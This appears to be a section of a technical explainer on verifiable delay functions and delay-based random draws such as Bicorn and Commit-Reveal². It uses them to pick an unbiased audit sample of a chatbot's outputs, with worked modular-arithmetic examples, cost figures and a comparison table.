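A *verifiable delay function* (VDF) is a calculation that takes a set number of steps, one after another, and comes with a short proof that lets anyone check the result quickly. The usual method is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number N. With N = 77, starting from 2 and squaring three times gives 4, then 16, then 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation. Real systems use a much larger N and enough squarings to produce the delay they need.

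Anyone who can split N into its prime factors can take a shortcut. If N is 77, for example, someone who knows that it is 7 × 11 can get the result of a million squarings almost at once. A developer that chose N itself could keep the factors and skip the delay. To prevent this, the parties can generate N in a joint ceremony that reveals the factors to nobody. They can also use another number system, called a class group, which needs no secret factors but requires more computation at each step.

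The simplest draw based on delay is Unicorn, which Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed in 2015. The developer and the auditor each publish a random number before a deadline, without committing to it first. They combine the numbers and run the result through the slow calculation to get the seed. Whoever publishes last can see the other's number but can't finish the calculation before the deadline, so they don't know which number would help them. Once both numbers are published, neither has anything left to withhold. However, someone has to do the slow calculation for every draw.

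*Cornucopia* (Christ, Choi and Bonneau) adapts Unicorn to many participants. A coordinator collects everyone's numbers and publishes one short value that stands for the whole collection, and each participant can check that their own number is in it. The seed is unpredictable if at least one participant is honest. Two parties don't need this, but it would let thousands of a chatbot's users contribute to an audit's seed.

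A *timed commitment* causes a delay only if its owner does not open it. The owner can open it immediately, and anyone else can force it open by a slow calculation. In an example from Mell and colleagues, everyone is due to reveal after five minutes, and forcing takes at least an hour. A party that refuses to reveal can then delay the result by only an hour.

### Bicorn step by step

In *Bicorn*, Choi, Arun and colleagues build a complete draw from timed commitments. The draw is as quick as ordinary commit and reveal when everyone cooperates, and needs only one slow calculation when someone doesn't. The example below uses N = 77 and a delay of three squarings.

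1. **Set-up.** The parties agree on a public number g and square it repeatedly to get h. Here g is 2 and h is 25. They do this only once and can reuse both numbers in later draws.
2. **Commit.** Each party picks a secret α and publishes c = g^α before a deadline. The developer picks 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8. The auditor picks 4 and publishes 2^4 = 16.
3. **Reveal.** Each party publishes its α, and anyone can check that g^α equals the commitment.
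4. **Fast case.** If both reveal, everyone computes h^α for each party and multiplies the results. The developer's part is 25^3, which leaves 71, and the auditor's is 25^4, which leaves 4. Their product, 284, leaves 53, which is the seed.
5. **Slow case.** If someone doesn't reveal, anyone can multiply the commitments and square the product three times. Here 8 × 16 leaves 51, and the squarings give 60, then 58, then 53.

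Both routes lead to the same seed because raising g to a secret power and then squaring gives the same result as squaring first and then raising to the power. A developer who withholds its 3 after seeing output 417 in the sample therefore doesn't change the sample. The auditor does the slow calculation, gets 53 and asks for output 417.

This basic version has a flaw at the commit stage. A developer who commits second can choose a number whose slow result it has already worked out, divide that number by the auditor's commitment and publish the answer as its own. When the parties multiply the commitments, the auditor's cancels out and the developer gets the seed it prepared. Choi, Arun and colleagues offer three ways to prevent this:

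- In Bicorn-ZK, each party proves that it knows the secret α behind its commitment, which the cheating developer does not.
- In Bicorn-PC, the parties first publish hashes of their commitments, so neither can fit its commitment to the other's.
- In Bicorn-RX, the parties raise each commitment to an extra power that depends on all the commitments together, so changing one of them changes the whole calculation.

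In Bicorn-ZK, the parties must check every proof, even when everyone reveals and anyone can check the secrets directly. If they skipped the proofs in that case, a developer could submit a valid commitment with a faulty proof and then choose between two seeds. Its number would count if it revealed, but if it refused, the slow route would begin and the others would notice the faulty proof and remove its number, which would change the seed.

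### What Bicorn costs

Choi, Arun and colleagues measured the cost on Ethereum, where users pay for computation and storage in units called *gas*. Bicorn-RX uses about 145,000 gas to commit and 425,000 to reveal, compared with 50,000 and 60,000 for ordinary commit and reveal. Bicorn-RX therefore cost about $6 per participant at the prices they assumed. In Bicorn-ZK, committing alone takes almost three million gas. In any version, checking the proof after a slow recovery takes at least another 2.3 million.

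A developer and an auditor can use any public noticeboard that neither can alter, so they don't need Ethereum. Their ordinary computers can handle the fast case, and the main cost is keeping a machine ready for the slow case. Choi, Arun and colleagues suggest a financial penalty for anyone who forces the others to use that machine. The penalty can be modest because it only has to cover the wasted time and electricity.

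Delay-based draws are newer than the other methods, and Bonneau cautions that they rely on relatively new cryptographic assumptions. But the blockchain network Chia has used a verifiable delay function (VDF) since 2021.

### The fastest computer in the world

Bicorn is safe only if nobody can force open the auditor's commitment before the developer's commitment is due. Otherwise, a developer with a fast enough computer could learn the auditor's secret and then choose its own secret to bias the sample.

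Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, estimate that specialised hardware is two to ten times as fast as a simple implementation. The evidence for this range is thin, since they cite a 2011 article on virtual machines, but it illustrates how a short delay could fail. Suppose forcing takes an hour on an ordinary computer and the parties have ten minutes to commit. A machine ten times as fast would finish in six minutes, before the commitment period ends. If forcing took a full day on an ordinary computer, the faster machine would need more than two hours, and the commitment period would be long over.

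A delay of a day is practical for an audit, but not for a blockchain that needs a new value every few seconds. The parties can also shorten the commit period by agreeing on an exact time.

After the commit deadline, a faster machine only lets its owner see the seed early. If the delay is one day and the developer's machine is three times as fast, the developer could know the sample 16 hours before an auditor using the slow route. A last revealer who refuses to reveal knows the sample immediately, since it already has every secret. Choi, Arun and colleagues advise assuming that cheats know the result from the commit deadline onwards. The developer must therefore fix its 1,000 outputs before that deadline.

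### Whether an attack pays

Shang and Chen argue that a VDF can be sound and still attract attackers if renting fast hardware costs less than the attack would earn. In their basic model, honest users need T seconds for the calculation. The attacker is δ times as fast and pays c dollars per second. An attack costs cT/δ, so it is unprofitable when

T ≥ (δ / c) × V

where V is the expected reward. With a threefold speed advantage and hardware at five cents per second, every dollar at stake requires a minute of delay. A reward of $10 needs about ten minutes and one of $50 needs about 50 minutes. Shang and Chen conclude that delays of a few seconds, which many blockchain designs propose, are not enough.

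The required delay depends heavily on the price of hardware. In another example, hardware rents in the cloud for $1.65 an hour, or less than a twentieth of a cent per second. The delay for a $50 reward then rises to 3.1 days, and a $10,000 reward would need 629 days.

The model does not fit an audit well. By the first set of prices, an audit that decided a $1 million contract would need a delay of almost two years, but this assumes that anyone who finishes before the honest users collects the whole reward, as a trader might by acting on early information. A developer that has already fixed its outputs and its secret can't use early knowledge to get a clean sample. It has to finish before its own commitment is due, which it can't do, however much it spends, if the fastest machine available needs longer than that.

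Some of the extensions to the model are also doubtful. Shang and Chen say that ten attackers who share hardware require ten times the delay, but they get this figure by comparing one attacker's share of the cost with the whole group's reward. The paper is more useful for warning against very short delays than for choosing a safe one.

### Drawing lots for the last place

Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, keep the ordinary reveal but choose its order at random, so that nobody can arrange to go last. Each participant hashes its secret to get an inner commitment and hashes that to get an outer one. The draw then has three stages:

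1. Everyone publishes their outer commitments.
2. Everyone publishes their inner commitments, and anyone can check that these hash to the outer ones. The hash of all the inner commitments together is a random value, Ω.
3. For each participant, the protocol hashes the difference between Ω and that participant's outer commitment. The participant with the largest result reveals its secret first and the one with the smallest reveals last. The hash of all the secrets is the seed.

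Someone still has to reveal last and can refuse to do so. Lee and Gee require a deposit to discourage this, but they leave formal security proofs and an analysis of the incentives to future work. They don't estimate the remaining risk. If the order is random, a given participant goes last one time in ten in a group of ten, and half the time in a group of two.

With only two parties, the benefit is therefore small. If the contract allows one restart, the developer's chance of a clean sample is 57% when it reveals last and 35% when it doesn't, an average of 46%. Its bias falls from 23 percentage points to about 11. The developer also knows whether it is last before it has to reveal its secret.

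The developer may be able to influence the order too. Whoever publishes second in stage 2 can compute the order first and refuse to continue if it doesn't like its place. If the parties then start again, its chance of going last rises from one half to three quarters, although it loses a deposit.

When the developer is the main suspect, a contract that makes it reveal first is better than a random order and needs no extra stage. A random order makes sense for two parties only if they distrust each other equally and would rather leave the last revealer's advantage to chance than give it to one side.

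Lee and Gee report that one version of their protocol cuts gas use by more than 80%. The saving comes from moving most messages off the blockchain, not from the random order. With two participants, the version that runs entirely on Ethereum uses about 569,000 units of gas, and the version that moves messages off the blockchain uses about 101,000. With ten participants, they use about 2.48 million and 176,000. A draw with three participants would have cost about $4.46 at average prices in late 2024.

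In the cheaper version, a leader collects the secrets and posts them on the blockchain at the end. The developer should not be the leader, because the leader knows the seed before it becomes public.

### Choosing a remedy

A developer and an auditor with a contract can start with the simplest measures: the developer reveals first, and a missing reveal counts as a failed audit. The auditor then reveals last, and so can work out the sample before deciding whether to reveal. If the developer won't accept that, Bicorn protects both sides without outsiders, provided that the delay is long and nobody knows the factors of N. The table also includes encrypted shares and drand for comparison.

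| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs | What it does to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | The deposit exceeds the gain from refusing | Tied-up money, which honest parties can lose by accident | Makes it expensive |
| Reputation | The last revealer has more to lose than to gain | Very little | Makes refusals visible |
| Missing reveal counts as failure | The developer needs to pass | An honest developer can fail by accident | Removes most of the developer's motive, but not the auditor's |
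| Waiting for the missing number | The owner keeps a backup | Delay, possibly without end | Prevents a second seed, but lets a party block the draw |
| Developer reveals first | The auditor is honest | Nothing | Prevents the developer's bias, but not the auditor's |
| Random order (Commit-Reveal²) | There are many independent participants | An extra stage and a deposit | Makes it less likely, but only by half with two parties |
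| Unicorn or Cornucopia | Nobody can finish the slow calculation before the deadline | A slow calculation for every draw | Prevents it |
| Bicorn | Nobody can force open a commitment before the commit deadline | Some extra computation, and a slow calculation after a refusal | Prevents it, though a refuser sees the seed early |
| Encrypted shares | Too few trustees collude to read a secret early or block its recovery | Recruiting trustees | Prevents it |
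| drand | Fewer than the threshold number of operators collude | Nothing for users | Prevents it |
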